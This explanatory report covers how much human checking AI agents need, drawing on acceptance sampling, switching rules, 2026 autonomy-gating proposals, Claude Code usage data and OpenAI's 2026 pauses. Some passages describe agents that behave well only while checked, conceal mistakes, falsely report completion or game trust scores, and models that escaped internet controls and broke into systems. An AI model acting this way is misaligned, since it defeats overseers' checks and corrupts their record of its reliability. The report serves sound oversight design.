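After 99 passes and one failure, the invoice agent's expected error rate is 1.96%. An unchecked invoice then costs the company $9.80 on average, 20 cents less than a check, so under the rule the agent can pay without a check. But the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 4.6%, and at that rate each unchecked invoice would cost $23 on average. The true rate has about a 40% chance of being above 2%, the point beyond which checking costs less.

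A company that cares only about its average costs should use the expected value rather than the upper bound, which ignores the possibility that the agent is better than it looks. The expected value already accounts for the possibility that it is worse. If the true error rate is 0.5%, checking 1,000 invoices a month costs $10,000 and prevents $2,500 in losses.

Cho and Sun (2026) take the cautious approach in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*. In their method, experts first judge a pilot sample of an AI system's answers. The system's answers are released without review only if those judgments show, at a chosen confidence level, that the error rate among released answers is below a set tolerance. The invoice agent would fail this test at a tolerance of 2% and 95% confidence, because an agent that gets exactly 2% of invoices wrong has a 40% chance of making at most one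 error in 100, and the test requires that chance to be no more than 5%.

In Cho and Sun's case study on financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts gave more verdicts. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well below the 5% tolerance, but people still handled three-quarters of the tasks. Simpler rules, which released answers that an AI verifier consistently scored highly, either exceeded the tolerance or released answers for at most 1.3% of tasks.

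The expected value and the upper bound differ most when the record is short. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports many office tasks in which an AI agent did no damage in eight runs. For each of these tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of damage extends to 37%, while a uniform prior gives an expected value of 10%. The invoice agent's record is longer, and another 135 passes in a row would bring its upper bound below 2%. Those checks would cost $1,350, whereas the company would lose $13,000 a month by not checking if the true failure rate were 4.6%.

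Lijo uses both approaches. The break-even error rate is calculated from average costs, but checking stops only when there is 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below it, which takes 352 checks without an error in the AI drafts example. Lijo also calculates that underestimating a high error rate by a factor of ten costs nearly five times as much as overestimating it by the same factor. This is a good reason to avoid optimistic guesses, but not a reason to avoid using expected values, which already give weight to the chance that an agent is very bad.

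The argument for caution is stronger when an error could do rare, severe or irreversible harm. A company can absorb many $500 losses, and good and bad luck will roughly even out, but it may not survive a single loss of $5 million. The record is also weak evidence about such risks. If a check costs $10 and an error loses $5 million, the break-even error rate is one in 500,000, and showing with 95% confidence that the agent's rate is lower would take about 1.5 million checks without an error. Until then, the expected value of letting the agent act unchecked depends mostly on the prior.

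*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a system that decides whether an AI agent may act on information it stored earlier. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is below one limit and the probability of serious harm is below another. GAO's rules also combined the approaches, but more crudely. Agencies could compare average costs for invoices up to $2,500, but normally had to check every larger one.

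### Different freedom for different actions

The same record can justify letting an agent take one action unchecked but not another. The table uses invented losses and assumes that each check costs $10 and catches every error, and that every action has an expected error rate of 1.96%.

| Action | Loss from a missed error | Break-even error rate | Average loss per unchecked case |
|---|---|---|---|
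| Choose an account code for stationery | $20 | 50% | $0.39 |
| Pay a regular supplier who refunds overpayments | $100 | 10% | $1.96 |
| Pay an ordinary invoice | $500 | 2% | $9.80 |
| Pay a new supplier | $5,000 | 0.2% | $98 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | $50,000 | 0.02% | $980 |

The choice between the expected value and the cautious bound affects only the ordinary invoices. The first two actions can go unchecked even at an error rate of 4.6%, and the last two need checks even at 1.96%.

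Error rates differ between actions too. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of financial document work. The models extracted fixed details from documents without error, but were right only 79.9% of the time when reconciling a balance with a list of transactions. One model was right 92.7% of the time overall but only 31.9% of the time on reconciliation. If a company used that overall record to set one level of autonomy for the model, it would give the model far too much freedom on reconciliation.

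A company can write these differences into the agent's permissions. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe a compliance agent that may flag suspicious transactions and file reports on them, but may not approve loans or execute trades. They also propose requiring more test scenarios and a higher pass mark before an agent moves to a higher level of autonomy.

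Some actions have such high stakes that a check alone isn't enough. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the bank details for a $5 million payment are wrong, and the available check gives the right answer 95% of the time. If the check finds nothing wrong, the chance of an error falls to about 0.1%, but the expected loss is still about $5,400. If a person could make the payment safely from scratch for $200, the company should choose that whatever the check shows, so the check is a waste of money. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the stakes rise, the best choice can move from acting, to checking first, to declining without a check.

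### Why reversible actions can come first

If the company can undo an error cheaply, a missed error costs less and the break-even rate rises. Suppose the company discovers 80% of wrong payments in time to recover the money, at a cost of $20 each, and loses $500 on each of the others. A missed error then costs $116 on average, and the break-even rate rises from 2% to 8.6%. The payments it doesn't discover in time account for $100 of that $116, because an action is reversible only if the company notices the error in time.

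GAO's *General Services Administration's Modified Proposal for Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices* (1989) accepted a plan to pay utility bills first and check some of them later. The agency would keep dealing with the same utilities, so it could deduct any overpayment from a later bill. It would check every bill that differed from its own estimate by more than 15%, plus a random 3% of the rest. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000) describes similar conditions for paying before confirming delivery. Suppliers had to agree to replace faulty goods and have a good continuing relationship with the agency. GAO suggested excluding new suppliers and any with a history of abuse.

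When an agent's work can be rolled back, a reviewer can also check it in batches. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the total effort required when a reviewer checks every k steps and the whole batch is redone if it contains an error. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of error and a check takes five times as much effort as a step. The total is then about six times the effort of the steps alone with a check after every step, but only about 1.5 times with a check after every 20 steps, including redone work. This assumes that each check is perfect and that nothing in the batch has had lasting effects, so an agent could draft 20 payments before a check but not send them.

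### What a check reveals about the agent

The break-even rule counts only the error that a check might catch on the current invoice. But each check also produces a verdict, which helps the company decide what to do with later invoices. Anand and Singh prove that considering only the current step is optimal in their model if the choice of check affects neither future errors nor what the decision-maker observes. The invoice company does not meet the second condition, because it gets a verdict only when it checks.

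This information can be worth much more than the errors caught. After 99 passes and one failure, leaving the agent unchecked is slightly better under the rule. Suppose the company checks the next 100 invoices anyway, then decides whether to check the following 1,000. On average, the 100 checks cost about $20 more than the losses they prevent. They have a 31% chance of revealing three or more errors, which would raise the expected error rate above 2% and lead the company to keep checking. Averaged over all possible results, having the option to keep checking saves about $1,740 on the later invoices. If only ten invoices remained after the 100 checks, the saving would be about $17, less than the checks' net cost of about $20.

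A check has this second value only if its result could change what someone does. When a missed error costs $20 and the break-even rate is 50%, a few more results are very unlikely to change the decision.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem apple tasting, because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite it. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) discusses methods whose regret, the extra loss from not knowing the best policy at the start, grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. With 100 times as many invoices, total regret would rise only about tenfold. An algorithm in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) mostly takes the action that reveals nothing, but sometimes switches to the one that reveals results and continues with it for as long as it has performed better since the switch. An invoice company could leave most invoices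 unchecked, run occasional spells of checking, and extend a spell if catching the errors saves more than the checks cost.

### Why checking should seldom stop completely

If only immediate costs mattered, the company should check either every invoice of a given kind or none, because each check has the same expected benefit. The main reason to check only a sample is to keep learning about the agent.

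Suppose the agent's error rate is 1%, so a $10 check prevents only $5 of losses on average. Checking 100 of the company's 1,000 monthly invoices has a net cost of $6,000 a year. If an update raised the error rate to 20%, unchecked invoices would cost the company about $95,000 extra a month. A CUSUM chart based on this sample would typically detect the change in about three days, after roughly $10,000 of extra losses. If the company would otherwise take two months to notice, checking the sample saves money on average when the chance of such a failure is above about 3% a year.

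Without new verdicts, the company's estimate of the error rate also goes out of date. In *GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling* (1988), GAO rejected an earlier version of the utility plan for a similar reason. GSA had proposed to check only bills that exceeded its estimates, which would have left the accuracy of the others "totally unknown". GAO suggested that GSA check fewer of the low-risk bills but never stop checking them entirely. In its 2000 guide, GAO expected full automation to remove the need for sampling before payment, but still called for periodic samples to test the system.

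Some of the remaining checks should be random, even if the agent can report which cases it finds difficult. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) considers groups of AI agents that vote on an answer and sometimes share a failure. When a shared failure made each agent wrong 80% of the time, checking the closest votes left 7.9% of answers wrong, compared with 9.1% for the same number of random checks. When that rate was 90%, random checks left fewer answers wrong (9.4% compared with 10.0%) because more of the errors were in votes that were not close.

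People can also lose the skill to check. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. With the best checker, staff detect 99.3% of errors while it works. But the organisation finds it cheapest to provide no routine practice, and staff detect only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a less informative checker, the organisation maintains more skill, and staff detect 75.0% when it first fails. These figures are illustrative, but the paper also cites observational research on colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4%.

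Some regulators require practice for this reason. An American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, and a reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. A company could require its reviewers to be able to catch a minimum share of errors without help. In Gan and Gan's illustration, maintaining enough skill to catch at least half of all errors whenever the best checker failed raised costs by about 15% over the plan with the lowest expected cost.

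## Rules for lowering and restoring autonomy

A reviewer who compared the agent's updated error rate with the cost threshold after every verdict might tighten and relax the checks every few days. An alternative is to agree in advance which results lower the agent's autonomy and which restore it. Factories have used rules like these since the 1940s, and several 2026 proposals for AI agents resemble them.

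### Switching rules in industrial inspection

During the Second World War, the US military needed a way to accept munitions without inspecting every item. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the sampling rules it developed grew into MIL-STD-105, which companies around the world also used for non-government contracts. The US Army stopped supporting the standard in 1995, but civilian bodies maintain its successors. The international one is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (third edition, 2026). ISO says it suits records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so a company could use it for invoices.

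The inspector divides the work into batches called lots and checks a random sample from each. If the number of defective items in the sample is no higher than a set acceptance number, the inspector accepts the whole lot. Suppose the invoice company treats each week's 250 invoices as a lot and sets a quality limit of 1% errors. The tables in the American version of the standard then prescribe a sample of 50 invoices and an acceptance number of one. If two or more of the 50 are wrong, the reviewer rejects the week's work and checks all of it.

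The results also determine how strictly the inspector treats later lots. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives these conditions:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened inspection | Two lots rejected out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots accepted in a row |
| Normal to reduced | A "switching score" of at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One lot rejected |
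| Tightened to a complete stop | Five lots rejected while on tightened inspection |

For the invoices, tightened inspection raises the weekly sample from 50 to 80 but still allows only one error. Reduced inspection uses a smaller sample, and the agent qualifies for it through a switching score. When the acceptance number is zero or one, each accepted lot adds two points to the score and a rejection resets it to zero, so the agent would need 15 good weeks in a row. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) describes skip-lot inspection, a further step added in the new edition, in which inspectors don't check some lots at all.

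ISO describes the switch to tightened inspection as an automatic protection for the customer. A responsible authority decides whether to allow less inspection than normal, which is an incentive for consistently good work.

The US Department of Defense issued a stricter standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, in 1996. Inspectors accept a lot only if its sample contains no defective items. Two rejections in five or fewer lots still lead to tightened inspection, which ends only after five lots are accepted and the contractor has corrected the cause of the defects. Reduced inspection requires ten accepted lots in a row, steady production, a satisfactory quality system and the government's agreement, and a single rejected lot ends it.

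If continuing defects keep a contractor on tightened inspection, the government can stop accepting the product until the contractor removes the causes. Inspection then restarts at the tightened level, so the contractor still has to show that the repair worked before normal inspection returns.

### Continuous sampling

An invoice agent produces a steady stream of work, which a company may not want to divide into lots. In 1943 Harold Dodge proposed a two-step plan for production lines.

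1. Check every item until *i* items in a row have passed.
2. Then check only a fraction *f* of the items, chosen without bias. As soon as one fails, return to step 1.

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out the mathematics. If each item has the same independent probability *p* of being defective, step 1 lasts for an average of (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ)/(p(1 − p)ⁱ) items, and step 2 for 1/(fp). The long-run share of items that the inspector checks is therefore

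f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ).

Suppose the invoice company requires 100 passes in a row and then checks one invoice in ten. For the table, suppose also that the reviewer catches and corrects every error on a checked invoice.

| Agent's error rate | Share of invoices checked | Share of all invoices paid wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

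The share paid wrongly peaks at about 1.09%, when the agent's error rate is about 2%. With a worse agent, fewer errors get through because the reviewer spends nearly all the time in step 1. The company can therefore limit its losses without knowing the agent's error rate in advance.

That limit depends on a constant error rate. In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that the plan guarantees a different limit without this assumption. Hryniewicz gives this worst case as (1 − f)/(1 + if), or 8.2% in this example. Producing it would take an all-knowing "evil demon" that gets every invoice right while the reviewer checks them all, then gets every invoice wrong once sampling begins. On average, nine wrong payments go out before the reviewer samples the tenth and the cycle starts again. This case is more relevant to an agent that can recognise when someone is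 checking its work than to a production line, where critics consider it unrealistic.

Hryniewicz thinks the plan's weakest point is that a single failure brings back full checking, so the amount of inspection can change often enough to disrupt the work. In 1951, Dodge and his colleague Torrey proposed a softer version, in which the inspector keeps sampling after a failure and returns to full checking only if another failure occurs within a set number of sampled items, usually *i*.

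If an agent gets 0.1% of its invoices wrong, Dodge's original plan would bring back full checking about once every ten months, and the softer plan about once every ten years. If the agent's error rate jumped to 5%, the original plan would return to full checking after about 200 invoices on average, and the softer plan after about 400. To guard against a sudden decline, Dodge and Torrey also proposed a third version, in which the inspector checks the next four items after a first failure and immediately returns to full checking if any of them fails.

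### Quick switching as a Markov chain

How long a system spends at each level depends on the conditions for leaving it. A clear example is a scheme that L. D. Romboski proposed in a 1969 doctoral thesis. The inspector starts with normal inspection, switches to tightened inspection after any rejected lot, and switches back after any accepted one. *Attribute Sampling Plans* works through a case in which the inspector always samples 20 items, and normal inspection allows one defective item but tightened inspection allows none.

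This is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Here the two states are normal and tightened inspection. Let Pₙ be the probability that the inspector accepts a lot under normal inspection, and Pₜ the probability under tightened inspection. If a fraction *p* of the items are defective, then

Pₙ = (1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ and Pₜ = (1 − p)²⁰.

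In the long run, switches in each direction must be equally frequent. If *x* is the share of lots under tightened inspection, then (1 − x)(1 − Pₙ) = xPₜ, which gives

x = (1 − Pₙ) / (1 − Pₙ + Pₜ).

At 2% defective, Pₙ is 0.940 and Pₜ is 0.668, so *x* is 0.060/(0.060 + 0.668), or about 8%.

| | 2% defective | 8% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate under normal inspection | 94.0% | 51.7% |
| Acceptance rate under tightened inspection | 66.8% | 18.9% |
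| Share of lots under tightened inspection | 8.2% | 71.9% |
| Acceptance rate for the scheme overall | 91.8% | 28.1% |

The scheme accepts lots from a good supplier almost as often as normal inspection would, and rejects lots from a bad supplier almost as often as tightened inspection would. The inspector doesn't need to know whether the supplier is good or bad, and never has to check more than 20 items per lot.

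Its drawback is that one lucky lot restores normal inspection, so a supplier with 8% defective items still gets normal inspection for 28% of its lots. The two-in-five rule for demotion and the five-in-a-row rule for return make this much rarer. With the same samples and acceptance numbers, that supplier moves to tightened inspection after about four lots. It would then need more than 5,000 lots on average to have five in a row accepted, though the rule about five rejected lots would stop inspection long before that. Without that stopping rule, less than 0.1% of its lots would get normal inspection.

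For a supplier whose items are 2% defective, the same rules lead to tightened inspection after about 93 lots on average, instead of about 17 with quick switching. But returning to normal inspection takes about 20 lots instead of one or two, so the supplier spends 17% of its lots under tightened inspection, twice the share with quick switching. Slow returns make it harder for bad suppliers to regain normal inspection by luck, but they also keep good suppliers under tightened inspection longer.

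### Proposals for AI agents

Three 2026 designs apply similar ideas to AI agents. None of their developers has shown that the demotion rules improve results in real work.

#### Correction rates in the Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that learns a professional's way of working and earns autonomy one skill at a time. At first it only observes. It then produces drafts in isolation, then drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts by itself under monitoring.

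The main measure is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a fixed-size window that a person had to correct. A skill can move up a tier only if its correction rate is below a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the company has a validated automatic quality score, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion. A skill is demoted automatically when its correction rate exceeds another limit, or when unfamiliar inputs make the agent too uncertain. To return, the skill must meet all the conditions for promotion again, including a new authorisation.

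Requiring improvement makes sense for a learner but causes problems for an agent that is already good. An agent that needed no corrections three windows ago cannot do better, so it cannot qualify. An agent with a steady correction rate of 1% and 100 outputs per window has only about a 35% chance of meeting this condition in any window. The invoice company could drop the condition for agents whose correction rate is already low.

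Weber and Taneja tested other parts of the design, but not promotion or demotion, in a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition. One AI model wrote the answers and another scored them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1 when the system used material about the professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, then recovered when the system switched to another way of producing answers.

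#### Evidence gates in Soei

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. An agent reaches a level for a class of tasks when it meets that level's evidence requirements. It loses the level automatically if one of its measures crosses a threshold in new tests or real use, for example after a model upgrade.

The gates rely on separating an agent's claims from what other evidence confirms. If a coding agent reports that a task is finished, the system looks for a test or another independent check after the agent's last edit. An invoice company could check its agent's verification notes in the same way.

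Khan and K S ran a prototype on records of 45 sessions between one developer and a coding agent. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent changed code ended without an independent check after the last edit. The agent also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, but only 42% of them were checked between the edit and being marked complete. The proposed target for the second-highest level is 95%.

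This suggests the gates would be hard to meet, but rates could differ greatly for other developers and agents. The prototype recorded only that a check had run, so a failed test counted as evidence in the agent's favour. The autonomy levels and automatic demotions remain untested because the prototype observed the agent without controlling it.

#### The trust score in AGENTCAP

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate between an agent and its tools. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, the gate decides whether to issue a short-lived permission for that action. It is mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The gate also keeps a trust score from 0 to 1 for each agent. With the default settings, the score starts at 0.8, a normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, and an anomaly removes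 30% of the score.

One anomaly therefore lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56. The gap to full trust grows from 0.20 to 0.44, and after *n* normal outcomes it is 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ, so the agent needs 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8. If two more anomalies follow instead, the score falls to 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second anomaly, and after the third the gate revokes all its permissions and confines it to a sandbox.

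The score gives extra weight to failures, so it is not an estimate of reliability. An agent with anomalies in 1% of its outcomes would average about 0.77 if the gate never confined it. A sample banking policy lets an agent send money only if its score is at least 0.8, so this agent would often be blocked.

An agent can also get stuck in the sandbox because the gate counts its own refusals as anomalies, including those caused by a low score. Under the sample policy, an agent that fell to 0.56 and then tried to make two ordinary payments would be refused twice and moved to the sandbox. The gate refuses every request there, so the agent cannot recover through good work. A simple fix would be to stop counting refusals caused only by the score.

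Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the whole system on two sets of simulated attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 33% to zero on one set and from 12% to zero on the other, and the agent could still do its tasks under attack almost as well. But the gate also checks other things, such as whether a payment's recipient came from a trustworthy source, so these results do not show how much the trust score contributed.

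They tested the score separately with 23 different settings. The agent entered the sandbox after between one and ten anomalies, and the gate approved the one legitimate request in each trial. This shows that the rule does what its formula implies, but not how often a good agent would lose its permissions or whether 30% is a sensible penalty.

### How far and how widely to demote

The designs differ in what leads to a demotion, how much of the system's work it affects and how the system recovers.

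| Rule | What lowers autonomy | What the demotion covers | What restores autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 2859-1 | Two rejected lots in five or fewer | One producer's process | Five accepted lots in a row |
| MIL-STD-1916 | Two rejected lots in five or fewer | One characteristic or group of characteristics | Five accepted lots and a corrected cause |
| Dodge's plan | One failure | The whole stream of work | A set number of passes in a row |
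| Digital Apprentice | High correction rate or too much uncertainty | One skill | Meeting the promotion conditions and a new authorisation |
| Soei | A measure passing its threshold | One class of task | Meeting the gate again |
| AGENTCAP | Each anomaly | One agent | Normal outcomes, until the sandbox |

#### Size of the step

Under ISO 2859-1, the invoice agent goes from 50 checks a week to 80, but Dodge's plan goes straight from checking one item in ten to checking every item. Hryniewicz also describes plans with several sampling rates. After a failure, some of these plans move to the next higher rate and others go straight to checking every item.

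Suppose the invoice company has four levels of checking: every invoice, one in two, one in four and one in eight. The agent moves up after 100 passes in a row at its current level. At one in eight, a checked invoice fails. If the agent's error rate has risen to 20%, moving back one level at a time lets through about four more wrong payments than going straight to full checking. At $500 each, those payments would cost about $2,000.

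If the agent is sound, however, going straight to full checking means about 160 more checks before it returns to one in eight, which would cost about $1,600 at $10 each. With these figures, the large step is cheaper on average only if at least 45% of such failures come from an agent that has become this bad. Small steps suit frequent minor failures, while a large step makes more sense just after an update, when a failure is more likely to mean a serious defect.

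#### Immediate stops

Rules that count failures can respond too slowly to a serious one. If the Digital Apprentice had a demotion limit of 5% and a window of 100 outputs, a $50,000 payment to a fraudster would add one percentage point to the correction rate, the same as a misfiled stationery bill. AGENTCAP likewise removes 30% for every anomaly. But Soei sets a zero limit on leaked credentials for agents that edit code without approval at each step, so a single leak would breach the gate.

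The invoice company could list the failures that stop an action immediately, such as paying a new bank account without verifying it or falsely reporting a check. The company does not need to wait for statistical evidence that the agent has become unreliable, because the stop limits losses while someone investigates. If the investigation finds that the action was wrongly marked as a failure, the company can lift the stop without requiring the agent to pass a new series of checks.

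#### Scope

Reducing a system's autonomy only for the tasks it does badly allows its good work to continue. *MIL-STD-1916* applies the switching rules separately to each product characteristic or group of characteristics. An invoice agent that chooses bad account codes could likewise keep its autonomy to match invoices with purchase orders.

But separate records can hide a fault that affects every kind of task. Suppose the company handles ten kinds of invoice and checks ten of each a month, and an update raises the agent's error rate from 1% to 3% on all of them. The combined record would show about three failures a month instead of one, but the record for any one kind would show only about one every three months, which is unlikely to lead to a demotion.

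The company therefore needs a combined record as well as the separate ones, and the likely cause of a failure should determine how widely it reduces the agent's autonomy. A failure on an unusual supplier layout would reduce autonomy only for that layout. If failures rise across several tasks after an update, the company should demote the new model version on all of them, or go back to the old version if it can. A false report justifies demoting the whole agent until someone has investigated, since it casts doubt on the rest of the record.

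### Conditions for return

Requiring five accepted lots in a row is a demanding test when the samples are large. On tightened inspection, the invoice reviewer checks 80 invoices a week for five weeks, and each weekly sample may contain at most one error. An agent with a 0.5% error rate has a 73% chance of passing all five weeks, compared with 4% for an agent with a 2% error rate.

AGENTCAP's requirement of 79 normal outcomes is a much weaker test. An agent with anomalies in 2% of its outcomes has a 20% chance of getting 79 normal ones in a row. An outcome also counts as normal unless the gate refuses it or the surrounding system labels it anomalous, so a wrong payment that nobody notices raises the score. And the agent could regain the freedom to make payments by looking up 79 account balances. The invoice company should require the agent to pass checks on the kind of work that failed, using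 checks that could have detected the same failure.

Requiring the company to correct the cause of a failure before restoring autonomy reduces the risk that a faulty agent passes its checks by luck and regains autonomy. This works well when the cause is specific, such as a missing rule for second-page discounts. It is harder to apply to a language model that occasionally misreads a digit, because nobody may ever find a fault to repair. Such an agent might then never regain autonomy, even if its error rate were acceptable. When an investigation finds no cause, the company could instead accept a longer run of passed checks.

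### False demotions

Even a good agent will sometimes have two bad weeks close together. The table applies the ISO switching rules to the weekly invoice samples, assuming every verdict is correct and errors are independent. The last column gives the chance that a demoted agent returns to normal inspection before five rejected weeks stop its work.

| Agent's error rate | Average time before demotion | Chance of return |
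|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8 years | 99.9% |
| 1% | 47 weeks | 88% |
| 2% | 9 weeks | 18% |
| 5% | 3 weeks | Less than 0.01% |

An agent exactly at the company's 1% limit is demoted about once a year, while one that is twice as good almost never is. Requiring two rejected lots close together distinguishes these agents much better than demoting after every rejection.

A reviewer's false alarms can cause a reliable agent to lose its autonomy. Suppose the agent makes no errors, but the reviewer wrongly fails 3% of correct invoices. The agent would move to tightened inspection after about five weeks on average. It would then have only about a 1% chance of leaving tightened inspection before the fifth rejection, and the company would typically stop its work about seven weeks after the demotion. A second person should therefore confirm each failed verdict before it counts towards a demotion, though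 the company can stop the agent before this confirmation if the possible loss is large.

Change-detection charts can also reduce false demotions. Hryniewicz reports that, in published comparisons, a continuous sampling plan based on cumulative sums returned to full checking much less often than Dodge's plans with the same limit on the share of defective items let through.

### Incentives to hide failures

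ISO says its standard is meant to put "economic and psychological pressure" on producers to maintain quality. A rejected lot costs the producer money, which gives it a reason to make better goods. An AI agent has no money to lose, so the pressure falls on its vendor, if the contract links payment to quality, and on the people whose workload grows when the company reduces the agent's autonomy.

Those people may include the reviewer. Under the company's version of Dodge's plan, a reviewer who fails one sampled invoice must then check at least 100 invoices in a row, which takes at least five hours at three minutes each. A reviewer who is unsure whether an account code is wrong may therefore pass the invoice to avoid the extra work, so a stricter rule could make the record less reliable. The company can reduce this temptation by giving the extra checks to someone else, or by adopting a rule that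 tolerates an isolated minor failure.

In the Digital Apprentice, a reviewer who stops looking carefully lowers the correction rate and so helps the agent gain more autonomy. To counter this, Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring how engaged reviewers are and occasionally seeding checks. The problem is greatest at the highest tier, where people intervene only in exceptional cases, so the demotion rule would work there only if random checks continued.

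Vendors and managers may also try to remove failures from the record after fixing them. *MIL-STD-1916* prevents this by applying its switching rules regardless of remedial action. A contractor can make a rejected lot usable by removing every defective item, but the rejection still counts towards tightened inspection. Taking another sample doesn't cancel the rejection either.

If the company reduces an agent's autonomy whenever the agent reports its own mistake, and the developer later trains the agent to keep its autonomy, the training could reward it for concealing mistakes. But ignoring reported mistakes would make the agent's record look better than it is. The company could instead count each reported mistake in full when estimating the error rate, but reduce the agent's autonomy by less than if a reviewer had found the mistake first.

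## Autonomy granted and withdrawn in practice

People already give AI agents more freedom, and take it away again, without any formal rule. Usage data from one coding agent show that its users loosen their checks as they gain experience. OpenAI restricted its own models through pauses in 2026 after they misbehaved. In aviation and driverless cars, a regulator can overrule the company that operates the system.

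### How users supervise a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action by default, but users can let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

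Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Similarly, an invoice reviewer might stop approving each payment and instead watch the list of outgoing payments, ready to halt one.

Self-selection could explain part of the change. The automatic approval figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent probably didn't use it that much, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

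Another possibility is that some users switched to automatic approval because they were tired of clicking. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If these users were no longer reading the requests, the switch removed little real oversight, but it doesn't show that they had started to supervise better.

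The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems, because wider use of automatic approval could raise the rate by itself. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic. If the share of automatic sessions rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even if users watch neither kind of session more closely. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures more sceptically, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Anthropic itself says that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the shift may come from people changing the default setting to suit their preferences.

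Users may interrupt an agent even when it has not failed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The study measured only how much freedom users gave the agent. It can't show whether their trust was warranted, because that depends on how often the agent's unattended work was wrong. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude itself classified which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic also did not give the success rate, and a rise from 45% to 90% would justify much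 more freedom than a rise from 10% to 20%.

Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, only about 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how long a person would need and the second measures how long the agent ran. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, which is probably too low to justify leaving important work unchecked.

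A direct test would be to have engineers check a random sample of automatically approved sessions from users at each level of experience. Even then, the results might not apply to invoices. Programmers can run code to see if it works, but Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in fields such as finance, where checking an agent's work may take much more effort.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

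OpenAI restricted its own models several times in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes pausing staff access to a model trained for long tasks after limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company used those failures to design new tests.

A more serious incident happened the same month, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

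In its research clusters, OpenAI first responded by stopping all runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided separately for each type of work whether that work could safely resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published this account on August 18.

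OpenAI acted partly because of the failures and partly because it had found early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Capability at that level would increase the potential harm from any further escape.

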